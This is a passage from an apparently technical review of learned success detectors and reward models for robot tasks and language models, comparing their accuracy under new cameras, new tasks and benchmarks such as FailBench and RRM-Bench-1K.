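4. The correct answer for a clip is "yes" if the clip ends in successful frames and "no" otherwise.

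If the agent puts the object on the bed during the second of three clips, the model gets the same question for each clip, with the answers "no", "yes" and "yes". Du and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo. They trained the layers that process images and connect them to text, but left the language model unchanged.

In the simulated house, one "yes" is enough to pass the whole attempt, because some tasks are actions that leave no lasting trace. After an agent hits a candle with a pillow, for example, the room may look the same as before. The drawback of this rule is that every extra clip is another chance of a false positive. If the detector wrongly answers "yes" to 5% of the clips from failed attempts, and these errors are independent, it passes 14% of failed attempts with three clips and 40% of those with ten. (The training attempts had 2.6 clips on average.)

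For the gears, the state of the scene shows whether the task is done, so the first and last clips are enough. An attempt to insert a gear counts as a failure if the gear was already in place at the start.

### New agents and new tasks in a simulated house

The simulated house contains furniture, toys and household objects. The instructions come from sessions where one person told another what to do, so their wording varies a lot. One person might ask for "the banana which is in the pantry" and another for "the yellow coloured object".

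DeepMind used these sessions to test agents (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*). The simulator replays the beginning of a recorded session, then the agent takes over and tries to finish the task. A rater watches the video afterwards and marks the first moment of success or failure.

The task-specific detector took 32 frames from the whole attempt, together with the instruction and anything the agent had written, and output a probability of success. Both detectors learned from the same 546,887 attempts. Du and colleagues then measured balanced accuracy in three tests:

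| Test | Task-specific detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen episodes | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, known tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Human raters reach about 88% because they sometimes disagree with one another, so a detector that scores 85% is close to human level. Abramson and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by people that raters had marked as failures. In 41 of them, the problem lay at least partly with the rating. Raters had mislabelled 11 successes and applied very strict criteria in 15 cases, for instance by rejecting an arrangement because a potted plant lay on its side. Another 15 were ambiguous, often because people disagreed about an object's colour.

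Both detectors scored higher on episodes from new agents than on unseen episodes from the training period, perhaps because the mix of tasks was easier. This is evidence against the broadest version of the claim that learned detectors work only under the conditions people annotated. But nothing in the paper suggests that the new agents had been trained against these detectors, and so rewarded for behaviour that fooled them.

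The drop was much larger on new tasks, where the task-specific detector did no better than guessing. Some of the new instructions used words that never appeared in training. The training tasks included arranging objects in an arc or a triangle, for example, and one new task was to arrange them in a square. Others involved a new object, such as a train engine, or a new action, such as hitting. The second test had also used new agents, but the drop there was smaller, so the new tasks are the likely cause.

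Fine-tuned Flamingo's accuracy also fell by 26 points, to 59.3%, which is only about a quarter of the way from guessing to human level. Suppose an agent's true success rate on the new tasks rises from 20% to 60% while each detector's error rates stay the same. The success rate measured by Flamingo would rise by about 7 points, compared with 28 points at the accuracy it had on known tasks. The rate measured by the task-specific detector would not rise at all.

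The test with new tasks contained 272,031 clips, so chance is unlikely to explain the 9-point difference between the detectors on those tasks. It is harder to know how well the result applies to other new tasks, because many clips can come from the same task. Abramson and colleagues describe a version of the test suite with 160 scenarios, in which each agent attempts each scenario ten times.

### A new camera and added objects

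In the second setting, a real robot arm inserted or removed small, medium and large gears in a basket. Each of the six tasks had its own classifier, but a single fine-tuned Flamingo model handled all six.

Both kinds of detector trained on video from a camera at the front of the basket. Du and colleagues then tested them on video from a camera at the back, and separately on front-camera video with two pegs and a board added to the scene. These are the balanced accuracies, in percent:

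| Task | Task-specific: original | Task-specific: new camera | Task-specific: added objects | Flamingo: original | Flamingo: new camera | Flamingo: added objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert small | 98.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 | 96.0 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| Insert medium | 98.4 | 53.1 | 85.0 | 94.4 | 89.8 | 95.6 |
| Insert large | 99.1 | 50.9 | 71.8 | 95.0 | 89.7 | 90.6 |
| Remove small | 97.3 | 85.8 | 93.6 | 82.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 |
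| Remove medium | 98.7 | 53.8 | 93.8 | 83.4 | 75.9 | 83.6 |
| Remove large | 98.4 | 72.8 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 84.7 |

With the new camera, the task-specific classifiers' average accuracy fell from 98% to 66%, and three of the six scored close to chance. Flamingo's average fell from 90% to 84%. A classifier that gives the same output for every frame would reject every attempt, because an attempt passes only if its first frame looks like a failure and its last like a success. It could still reach 50% accuracy here. Du and colleagues do not report false positives and false negatives separately, so it isn't clear whether any of the classifiers rejected every attempt in this way.

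Some classifiers failed less badly than others. The one for removing the small gear still reached 85.8% with the new camera, 9 points above Flamingo. A developer who had tested only that classifier might have concluded that moving the camera was fairly safe.

Adding objects lowered scores less. The largest drop was 27 points, for the task-specific classifier on inserting the large gear. With the added objects, the task-specific classifiers averaged 88% and Flamingo averaged 89%. Flamingo scored higher on all three insertion tasks, but the task-specific classifiers scored 8 to 11 points higher on all three removal tasks. Across the whole table, the task-specific classifiers scored higher in 10 of 18 comparisons.

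Flamingo's main advantage was that its accuracy changed less. It was already weak at removal with the original camera, and Du and colleagues suspect this was because the data contained five times as many examples of insertion as of removal. Removing a gear looks like a video of inserting it played backwards, so a model that learns both tasks has to give opposite answers to similar videos.

### Did the original test flatter the detectors?

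The test with the original camera is seriously flawed because it included all the training episodes and only 2,076 others. Du and colleagues evaluated 50,000 to 60,000 episodes per task, so at most about 4% were new. A classifier that was right on every training episode and on only 60% of the new ones would still score 98.4%, the same as the task-specific classifier for inserting the medium gear. Part of that classifier's drop with the new camera could therefore have been due to the episodes being new rather than to the camera.

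Another experiment in the paper helps to separate the two. Du and colleagues trained both methods again on only 100 to 200 episodes per task and used the same test, so almost every test episode was now new:

| Task | Task-specific, 100–200 episodes | Flamingo, 100–200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert small | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Insert medium | 70.2% | 85.3% |
| Insert large | 89.7% | 93.2% |
| Remove small | 86.7% | 70.5% |
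| Remove medium | 95.3% | 86.7% |
| Remove large | 95.7% | 87.1% |

For removing the medium gear, a task-specific classifier trained on very little data scored 95.3% on mostly new episodes from the original camera. The classifier trained on all the data would presumably have done at least as well on new episodes from that camera, yet it scored 53.8% with the new camera. Most of that drop must therefore come from the change of camera rather than from unfamiliar episodes. The corresponding scores were 89.7% and 50.9% for inserting the large gear, and 95.7% and 72.8% for removing it.

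The evidence is weaker for inserting the medium gear (70.2% versus 53.1%). For the two tasks with the small gear, we can't tell from the comparison how much of the drop came from the camera.

With the small training sets, Flamingo was more accurate than the task-specific classifiers at all three insertion tasks, by up to 15 points, but less accurate at removal. Pretraining may therefore reduce the annotation needed for insertion. Flamingo's score for removing the medium gear was 3 points higher than with the full data. That fits the suspicion about imbalance if the small sets contained similar numbers of episodes for each task, but its score for removing the small gear fell by 12 points.

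### Pretraining or architecture?

Du and colleagues suggest that Flamingo coped better with change because of its pretraining. *Flamingo* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, describes web training data that included 1.8 billion images with short captions, 312 million with longer descriptions and 27 million short videos with descriptions. The task-specific gear classifiers also started from a pretrained network, but one pretrained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Their training also used artificially altered images, a standard way to make a classifier less sensitive to visual changes.

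The explanation is plausible, especially for the new tasks in the simulated house. The task-specific detector there learned its representations of words from the annotated attempts, so it could not learn what "hit" meant if the word never appeared in them. Flamingo's language model had already been trained on text that used the word in many contexts.

But the two methods differed in several other ways:

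- In the house, the task-specific detector judged 32 frames from the whole attempt at once, while Flamingo judged clips of eight frames and passed an attempt if any clip passed.
- For the gears, the task-specific classifiers judged single frames and received no instruction, while Flamingo received clips and a question.
- Each gear classifier learned one task, while Flamingo learned all six and could have picked up features that they share.

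Any of these differences could have affected how well a detector worked on a new task or with a new camera. Using single frames is perhaps the least likely cause in the gear experiments, because Du and colleagues found that giving the task-specific classifiers more frames did not improve their accuracy over whole episodes.

A direct test of pretraining's role would train Flamingo's architecture from random weights on the same annotations. If its accuracy also collapsed with the new camera, pretraining would be the likely reason for Flamingo's stability. Du and colleagues did not report such a test, and they present this explanation as a hypothesis. Even Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) changed architecture and pretraining together when they tested whether *Robometer*, their much newer robotic reward model, needed a pretrained model.

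Pretraining was certainly not enough by itself. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo scored 50% in all three tests in the simulated house.

### Videos of everyday life

The third setting was Ego4D, a public collection of videos that people recorded with wearable cameras during everyday tasks such as washing dishes and gardening. Annotators had described each action in a short sentence and marked when an object began to change state. Du and colleagues used Flamingo to turn the descriptions into questions, so that "C rolls the dough" became "Did the person successfully roll the dough?"

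The researchers treated the start of the change as the moment of success and used earlier frames from the same eight-second clip as failures. Fine-tuned Flamingo scored 99% on the training clips but only 62% on clips from new videos. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo scored 50% with no examples in its prompt and 52% with four.

The 37-point gap shows that the model could fit its training clips almost perfectly without learning a rule that worked on new ones. A test made mostly of training episodes, like the original gear test, is therefore a poor measure of a detector.

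Ego4D is an unusual test of success detection because its "failures" are early moments of actions that the person went on to complete. The detector has to recognise whether the dough has started to change, but never has to recognise a botched attempt. Du and colleagues also had no task-specific detector for these videos, so we can't tell from the 62% whether Flamingo would have done better than one.

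### Policies trained on filtered demonstrations

Du and colleagues also tested whether their gear detector was accurate enough to select training data. Fine-tuned Flamingo sorted human demonstrations into successes and failures, and policies learned to imitate only the successes. In 20 trials per task, with a person resetting the gears each time, the policies inserted the small, medium and large gears 55%, 65% and 70% of the time, and removed them 60%, 75% and 60% of the time.

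For one task, inserting the large gear, they also trained a policy on demonstrations selected by the task-specific classifier. This time the robot worked through different tasks in sequence, so other gears might already be in place when an attempt began. Over 100 attempts, the policy succeeded 30% of the time when trained on Flamingo's selection and 33% when trained on the classifier's.

Du and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the difference in the detectors' accuracy did not lead to a large difference between the policies. But with 100 attempts each, the true difference could be more than 10 points in either direction. Both detectors were also very accurate on this task with the original camera (95.0% and 99.1%), so they probably selected mostly the same demonstrations.

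Filtering videos from the new camera would have been more informative, since the same task-specific classifier scored 50.9% there and Flamingo scored 89.7%. Du and colleagues also did not report results for a policy that imitated every demonstration, so the success rates don't show how much the filtering helped.

None of these policies was trained directly with a detector's output as the reward. Du and colleagues wrote that this would first require more work on reward hacking and on the effects of false positives and false negatives. They also noted that running a large vision-language model takes a lot of compute, which makes it harder to judge attempts during training.

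### A smaller test with MiniGPT-4

In *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, Luo (2024) tried the same approach with MiniGPT-4, an openly available vision-language model. The paper is a short report from an undergraduate programme at a conference, and its tests are small. But it reports false positives and false negatives separately, which Du and colleagues do not.

Luo used two collections of robot videos. The UR5 collection has 896 trajectories of four tasks, all at the same table. The Bridge collection has 60,096 trajectories in 24 environments, including kitchens and sinks. Luo labelled images by their position in the video, without anyone judging each attempt. The last three images of a trajectory counted as success, and five random images from earlier in it counted as failure. As with Ego4D, these failures are mostly unfinished attempts, so the results may be weak evidence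 about attempts that end badly.

A few examples of a new task were enough to make a detector accurate when nothing else changed. Before fine-tuning, MiniGPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 49% at judging whether a robot had swept a cloth to the left side of the table. Fine-tuning on five trajectories of that task raised this to 92%, and using 25 raised it to 95%.

Luo then changed the test images or the instruction for the detector trained on 25 trajectories, and also tried training on Bridge:

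| Training data | Test on cloth sweeping | Balanced accuracy | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 UR5 trajectories | Original images and instruction | 95% | 2% | 8% |
| 25 UR5 trajectories | Paraphrased instruction | 94% | 0% | 12% |
| 25 UR5 trajectories | Altered images | 75% | 0% | 51% |
| 400 Bridge trajectories | Original images and instruction | 52% | 2% | 94% |
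| 25 UR5 and 400 Bridge trajectories | Original images and instruction | 90% | 3% | 17% |

Paraphrasing the instruction made almost no difference. Likewise, in the simulated house, both detectors did well on the first two tests, which included rephrased versions of known tasks. New wording for a familiar task seems much easier to handle than a new task.

The altered images caused a 20-point drop, although Flamingo had performed fairly well after a real change of camera. The alterations included rotation, cropping, blur and added shapes, which may have been harder to handle than a new camera. MiniGPT-4 also keeps its image encoder fixed, whereas Du and colleagues trained Flamingo's encoder on the robot videos. Either difference could explain the result, and so could the much smaller training set.

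In these tests, the errors under changed conditions were nearly all false negatives. A detector that rejects half of the successes can still filter data, but the Bridge-trained detector rejected 94% of them, which would give an agent very little to learn from. Adding the 400 Bridge trajectories, which came from a different setting, to the 25 UR5 ones made the detector slightly worse.

Errors on new tasks were more harmful. Luo trained a detector on the 400 Bridge trajectories, most of which showed distinct tasks, and tested it on 25 trajectories of unseen Bridge tasks. Its balanced accuracy fell from 87.6% on the training data to 70.3% on the unseen tasks, where it labelled a third of the failures as successes. When Luo trained MiniGPT-4 on two UR5 tasks and tested it on the other two, the detector did not generalise. Both detectors started from the same pretrained model, so the variety of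 tasks in the annotations probably explains much of the difference.

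## Do pretrained vision-language models and broader data solve the problem?

Fine-tuned Flamingo worked fairly well with a new camera but did poorly on new tasks. Developers have since tried stronger pretrained models and training data from many more robots, tasks and kinds of failure. This has helped, and the best models can now usually pick the most complete of several attempts at a task. But when Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 detectors on videos from 14 sources, even the best one misjudged about one attempt in four.

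### Scoring images against text with CLIP

The simplest way to get a reward from a pretrained model involves no training on robot data at all. VLM-RM (2023), one of the early methods in the survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues, uses CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers **u** and a sentence into a list **v** of the same length. The two lists point in similar directions if the sentence describes the image well. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

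*r* = **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|).

To get a reward for a new task, the developer only has to describe the goal in words, such as "a cup on a shelf".

The similarity score has no built-in threshold for success. Suppose an image of the cup on the shelf scores 0.30, one of the cup held just above the shelf scores 0.29, and one of an empty shelf scores 0.22. A threshold of 0.295 would work here, but a different camera could easily shift all three scores by more than the 0.01 that separates success from failure. Liang, Lin and colleagues also note that a similarity score for a whole image averages away small changes. When the gripper lets go of the cup, only a few pixels may change.

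Most recent methods instead fine-tune a vision-language model on labelled robot videos. This requires examples of failure, which are scarce because large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

### How RoboReward makes failures from successes

*RoboReward* describes two ways to make failures from a successful video without filming anything new:

- **Changing the instruction.** A vision-language model describes the video, and a language model then proposes other instructions that the same actions would fulfil only partly or not at all. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, "place pepper in the shelf" would earn partial credit, because the robot did move the pepper. "Clean the pot on the stove" would earn none.
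- **Cutting the video short.** The instruction stays the same, but the video ends early, midway or late in the attempt, before the robot has finished.

Each example gets a grade from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success), and another model discards examples whose grade doesn't fit the video. The changed instructions can mention objects that the robot handled, so they are harder to reject than those that Du and colleagues borrowed from unrelated videos.

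The successful videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 types of robot. The dataset also includes attempts from RoboArena, where the failures are real and people scored the progress. The developers used 45,072 examples to fine-tune the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL.

They then built a benchmark of 2,831 examples whose original task descriptions did not appear in training. People checked every grade. The results below are the average distance between a model's grade and the correct one, so lower is better:

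| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena part |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, and RoboReward-8B had a lower error than much larger models. But on videos of one two-armed robot, its error was 1.394, about twice its average.

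The developers also trained the 4B model without some of the artificial failures:

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena part |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The artificial failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the test failures were real. Nearly all of the improvement came from the rest of the benchmark, where the same pipeline made both the training and test failures. Part of the 1.450 may also reflect a shortcut, because without artificial failures every training video from Open X-Embodiment had a grade of 5, and a model could fit those videos by recognising where they came from.

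Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that neither shortening videos nor changing their instructions produces examples of a robot that attempts the right task but puts the object in the wrong place.

### Robometer: comparisons that widen the data

Robometer uses a different method to learn from failures, which is to compare trajectories. It starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and trains on more than a million trajectories, covering 21 types of robot as well as videos of people. Many of the robot trajectories are failures with no progress label. Ranking an attempt in which a robot dropped a cup below a successful one is much easier than scoring how much progress the robot made before dropping it.

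Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues therefore combined three losses. One trains the model to predict progress in successful demonstrations, where frame *t* of *T* has a target of *t*/*T*. Another trains it to recognise the final frame as a success. The last trains it to predict which of two videos better fulfils an instruction, using three kinds of comparison:

- **Different quality.** Two attempts follow the same instruction, and the more successful one should win.
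- **Different task.** Two videos show different tasks, and the one that matches the instruction should win.
- **Rewinding.** A program plays part of a successful video backwards, so that a cup on the shelf returns to the table. The original version should win.

Both videos in a pair always have eight frames, so that the model can't learn to choose the longer one.

The researchers tested the model on new videos from six scenes at three institutions, which were not in the training data. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well it ranked attempts. This is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. RoboReward-4B scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when trained on its own, larger dataset. Without ties, these scores would mean the models ordered 75%, about 78% and 82% of pairs correctly.

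The two 4B models start from the same pretrained model, so the step from 0.50 to 0.55 suggests that Robometer's training method helped. But RoboReward outputs only five grades, and any ties lower its τ. The larger dataset had a bigger effect, although breadth alone was not enough. ReWiND, an earlier reward model that learns from progress labels and rewound videos but not from comparisons between attempts, scored only 0.01 after training on the same million trajectories. (It also has a different architecture, so the missing comparisons may not explain all of the gap.)

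Preference data, in the form of comparisons, helped Robometer, a reward model, generalise. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' criticism of reward models trained on narrow human annotations, because a program built Robometer's comparisons from what the datasets already recorded, without human judgements. A comparison that ranks a demonstration above a failed attempt contains much the same information as two success labels. The comparisons were useful mainly because they let the developers add a wide range of failures. The progress and success losses supplied the absolute scale that comparisons leave undetermined.

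### FailBench: 13 detectors, 14 sources

RoboReward and Robometer each introduced their own benchmark. Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench to test detectors on collections that different groups had recorded for different purposes. It contains 2,197 attempts from 12 real-world and two simulated sources, and 54% of the attempts are failures. About three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged or made by altering successful examples.

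The success labels came from the original sources. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any that had a wrong or ambiguous label. They then tested six general-purpose vision-language models, two models trained for robotics but not for failure detection, and five specialised failure detectors. These are some of the balanced accuracies, in percent:

| Detector | Type | Average over sources | Assembly tasks |
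|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 77 | 60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General-purpose | 75 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 69 | 54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General-purpose | 69 | 49 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 63 | 53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 62 | 50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robotics | 61 | 49 |

Testing a detector on data from only one source can be very misleading. Gemma-4 scored 95% on one set of staged failures but 58% on assembly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89% on moving objects between bins but detected only 40% of 30 staged failures in a kitchen.

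The assembly videos show people remotely controlling a robot arm to align, insert and twist parts on a small board. Judging these attempts may require a detector to distinguish a fully inserted peg from one that stopped just short. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that detectors perform well when success depends on which object moved, but close to chance when it depends on physical contact.

This explanation fits the examples they describe, but they did not label every attempt by the evidence needed to judge it, and they present the pattern as their reading of a small number of errors. Small parts or a lack of knowledge about this board could also explain the low scores. The 60% figure is not a firm ceiling either, because with only 124 assembly attempts a score could easily be off by eight points, and in a later run Gemma-4 reached 61% on the same videos.

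The five specialised detectors all scored below the general-purpose models they came from:

| Specialised detector | After specialised training | Base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViFailback-8B | 58.7% | 67.5% | −8.8 |
| RoboReward-8B | 61.9% | 67.5% | −5.7 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 51.4% | 55.5% | −4.0 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 50.3% | 50.6% | −0.3 |
| Guardian | 62.7% | 62.9% | −0.2 |

The last two differences are too small to count as evidence of harm. Guardian nearly tied with its base model overall, but its specialised training had helped a lot on familiar data and made it somewhat worse elsewhere. On the two FailBench sources that come from Guardian's own developers, it scored 85% and 74%, while its base model scored 56% and 58%. On the other 11 sources, Guardian averaged 59.6% and its base model 63.9%.

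RoboFAC-7B, which outputs "failure" for almost everything, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures.

FailBench covers only robot arms with two-fingered grippers working on tabletops. It also doesn't include the newest general-purpose models, so its 77% may not be the best a current model can do.

### Why RoboReward-8B led one benchmark but not the other

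RoboReward's benchmark measures the error in a grade, while FailBench measures yes-or-no verdicts. A model can have low grading error and still be a poor success detector. Suppose half of the attempts succeed and deserve a 5, and the other half fail and deserve a 3. A model that gives every attempt a 4 has an average error of 1, and so does a model that gives every success a 5 and every failure a 1, but only the second model separates the successes from the failures.

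The cut-off matters too. If only a 5 counts as success, a successful attempt graded 4 adds one point of error on RoboReward's benchmark but becomes a false negative on FailBench. Navasardyan and colleagues do not report their cut-off, but they do report that RoboReward-8B's errors overlapped heavily with those of RoboFAC-7B, which rejects nearly every success. Most of RoboReward-8B's errors were therefore probably rejected successes. A more lenient cut-off might have helped with these, but not with the 30 staged kitchen failures, all of which the model passed.

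A comparison with the base model on individual sources suggests that the advantage also depended on the type of failure:

| FailBench source | RoboReward-8B | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward's own benchmark | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| RoboArena | 69.0% | 68.0% |
| RH20T, remote-controlled robots | 63.2% | 59.2% |
| Robometer's real videos | 52.5% | 68.3% |
| Robometer's simulated videos | 48.3% | 67.3% |

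RoboReward-8B had no advantage even on 100 videos from its own benchmark. This sample left out attempts graded 1 or 4, which excluded every attempt that made no progress at all. Training on changed instructions may help most on those attempts. On Robometer's videos, RoboReward-8B performed close to chance, although its base model did not.

Fine-tuning also left Qwen3-VL's image encoder unchanged. The model could therefore learn to use different visual features when judging an attempt, but not to extract new ones, such as a feature that shows whether a gripper has closed around an object.

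### The four contrast tests of RRM-Bench-1K

Liang, Lin and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K to test whether models rely on shortcuts such as purposeful motion or the passing of time. Its 1,117 videos show real robots attempting 52 tasks, and it has four groups of contrasting cases:

| Test | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | A robot makes a wiping motion but the stain remains | Score it below an attempt that removes the stain |
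| Constraints | A robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below a correct placement |
| Persistence | A robot shelves some books, then knocks the shelf over | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Visibility | The camera can't see what the robot put in a drawer | Withhold judgement or show more uncertainty |

The evaluation covered 27 models, including 19 specialised ones. For each second in which true progress changed, it measured whether the model's output moved in the same direction. About 90% of the 17,381 changes were rises, so a program that always outputs "rise" is usually right, and the falls are the harder test.

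The first two groups, motion without effect and broken constraints, contain 34 failed attempts. Liang, Lin and colleagues counted how many of these got a final score at least as high as the median for complete successes at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters, 6% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% to 72% for several other specialised models. The sample is so small that the best models differ by only one or two videos.

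Misplaced objects were especially hard to detect while the robot was still working. True progress fell 54 times after an object was misplaced. The general-purpose models detected 4% to 35% of these falls when they compared two frames at a time, and at most 6% when they scored all frames of a video together. Even the higher rates were little better than guessing, because the models that detected more of these falls also produced more false alarms.

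Most of the same models were much better at recognising a dropped object. A drop looks like a setback, but placing a product in the wrong basket looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction. Specialised training did help with drops. Robometer detected these falls 19 percentage points more often than it predicted a fall overall, although no specialised model detected more than half of them.

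**Success that doesn't last.** When the robot knocked over the bookshelf, five of the nine models shown on that video lowered their scores, while two others ended with a higher score than before the accident. Robometer detected 55% of the 66 falls of this kind. RoboReward-4B detected none, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most small changes. The 66 falls come from only seven attempts, so one unusual video could greatly affect these results.

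Hiding the decisive evidence made 24 of 26 models worse at recognising rises and falls. In one video, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 100% from the front camera, which showed every step, but 4% from the robot's wrist camera, which faced the front of the drawer.

Liang, Lin and colleagues report that no model could signal that a view was insufficient. For general-purpose models, this result depends partly on the prompts. The prompt for comparing two frames allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers, and six of the seven general-purpose models reported progress in 55% to 99% of cases where the camera showed nothing relevant. When they scored whole videos and could leave a score unchanged, they raised it in at most 7% of cases. These models may therefore detect missing evidence better than the two-frame prompt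 let them show.

The models were much better at ranking finished attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt in 85% of tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice. Of the 10% of attempts that each model scored highest, all of Robometer's and 93% of RoboReward-4B's were complete successes, compared with 47% for a random selection.

RoboReward's 93% is consistent with the 8B version's poor result on FailBench, because a model that wrongly rejects many successes can still be right about the few attempts it scores highest.

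Robometer also outperformed RoboReward on this independent benchmark, with a τ of 0.47 for ranking finished attempts, compared with 0.31 for RoboReward-4B. But GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, reached 0.70, so specialised training, even on broader robot data, still did not beat stronger general pretraining. Larger specialised models were little better at following rises and falls than smaller ones.

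### Longer reasoning and majority votes

Many detectors can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so letting them reason for longer is an obvious remedy. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma-4's reasoning and found that it tended to default to success unless there was clear evidence of failure. In one video, a toy was left at the mouth of a drawer. The reasoning included the question of whether the toy was inside but no answer, and the model marked the attempt as a success. In another video, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it.

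Gemma-4 wrote an average of 1,868 characters of reasoning when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Difficult videos may cause both longer reasoning and more errors, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning is useless. A proper test would give the same model more room to reason about the same videos, but Navasardyan and colleagues did not run one. In their closest comparison, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason scored 69% and the ordinary version scored 67.5%, though the two may have been given different prompts.

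Different models often misjudge different videos, but their errors overlap enough that combining detectors helps only slightly. If the three strongest detectors made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 83% of the time, and all three would be wrong on about 39 of the 2,197 attempts. In practice, all three were wrong on 134, and the vote was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for the best model alone. On assembly tasks, the vote was right only 55% of the time. The two-point overall gain is small for roughly three times the computation, although it might be worthwhile when errors have serious consequences.

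### Cropping and extra cameras

Cropping videos to the relevant area gave slightly more improvement. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the instruction and four frames from a video, and asked it to draw a box around the area that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. They then cropped the video to that box and asked the same model for a verdict. They left videos from moving cameras uncropped.

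Cropping raised Gemini's average balanced accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7%. It corrected 223 of 2,166 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 63. Accuracy rose by 11 points on one source, a set of simulated videos where the important object was small, but fell by about 4 points on two others. On assembly, it rose from 57% to 59%.

The improvement seems to come from removing distractions. With Gemma-4 as the detector, blacking out everything outside Gemini's box averaged 78.4%, almost as good as the 78.7% from cropping. Enlarging the cropped area to fill the frame gave a smaller gain. If the original pixels don't show a peg's final position clearly, enlarging them adds no information.

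A second camera can show what the first one missed. When Liang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol three views together, it recognised rises and falls better than it did from one view or by majority vote over its verdicts on the separate views. Several specialised models improved too. But models don't always combine views correctly. Gemma-4 marked one FailBench attempt as a success even though two of the three camera views it received showed some grapes still on the table. From the third angle, the grapes appeared to be in the robot's gripper.

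For assembly, sensors other than cameras might help more. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, which could provide direct evidence of contact. Navasardyan and colleagues tested the detectors only on images and instructions, so they did not measure how much these signals would help.

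## Do reward models for language models fail in the same way?

Reward models for language models also lose accuracy when conditions change, although the losses are usually smaller than in the robot tests. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model trained on one dataset of helpfulness comparisons was on average about 8 points less accurate on a second dataset than a model trained on the second. By comparison, Du and colleagues' gear classifiers lost 32 points when the camera moved.

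### New inputs and new standards

For text, the subject of the request, the style of the answers, the model that writes them and the people who judge them can all change between training and use. A reward model trained on cooking questions may have to judge answers about law. One trained on a weak model's answers may learn to spot obvious mistakes but miss a stronger model's subtler ones. Fein and colleagues' reward model for stories, trained on stories by Reddit users, was much less accurate on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

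If only the subject, style or writer changes, the old labels are still correct, but a change of annotators can change which label is correct. For example, when a user asks how to open a lock without a key, one team of annotators might prefer a refusal, while another team, at a company that trains locksmiths, might prefer clear instructions. A reward model that predicts the first team's preferences perfectly would be wrong about this pair of responses by the second team's standard, and more labels from the first team couldn't correct it.

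If two teams of annotators disagree about 20% of pairs, even a reward model that predicts the first team's choices perfectly will match only 80% of the second team's. A developer can estimate this limit by asking the second team to label some of the pairs the first team labelled.

When a request states what the user wants, however, that preference is part of the reward model's input. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to such requests. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then a separate request to suit each answer. One task was to define armed robbery. A terse, formal answer suited a request for a precise legal definition, a long, casual one suited a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers, and neither suited the other request.

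The best of 24 reward models chose the right answer in 70% of pairs, but ranked it first of four only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some labels may be wrong, because people inspected only a fifth of the tasks, but the low scores suggest that reward models often score answers by their style without properly checking them against the request.

### From one preference dataset to another

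Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The helpfulness datasets differ in both answer length and how the answers were judged. In Anthropic Helpful, people chose between fairly short answers, and the preferred ones average 56 tokens (words or parts of words). In HelpSteer3, several annotators graded each pair, and the preferred answers average 389 tokens. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the answers.

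The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on each dataset's own labels:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
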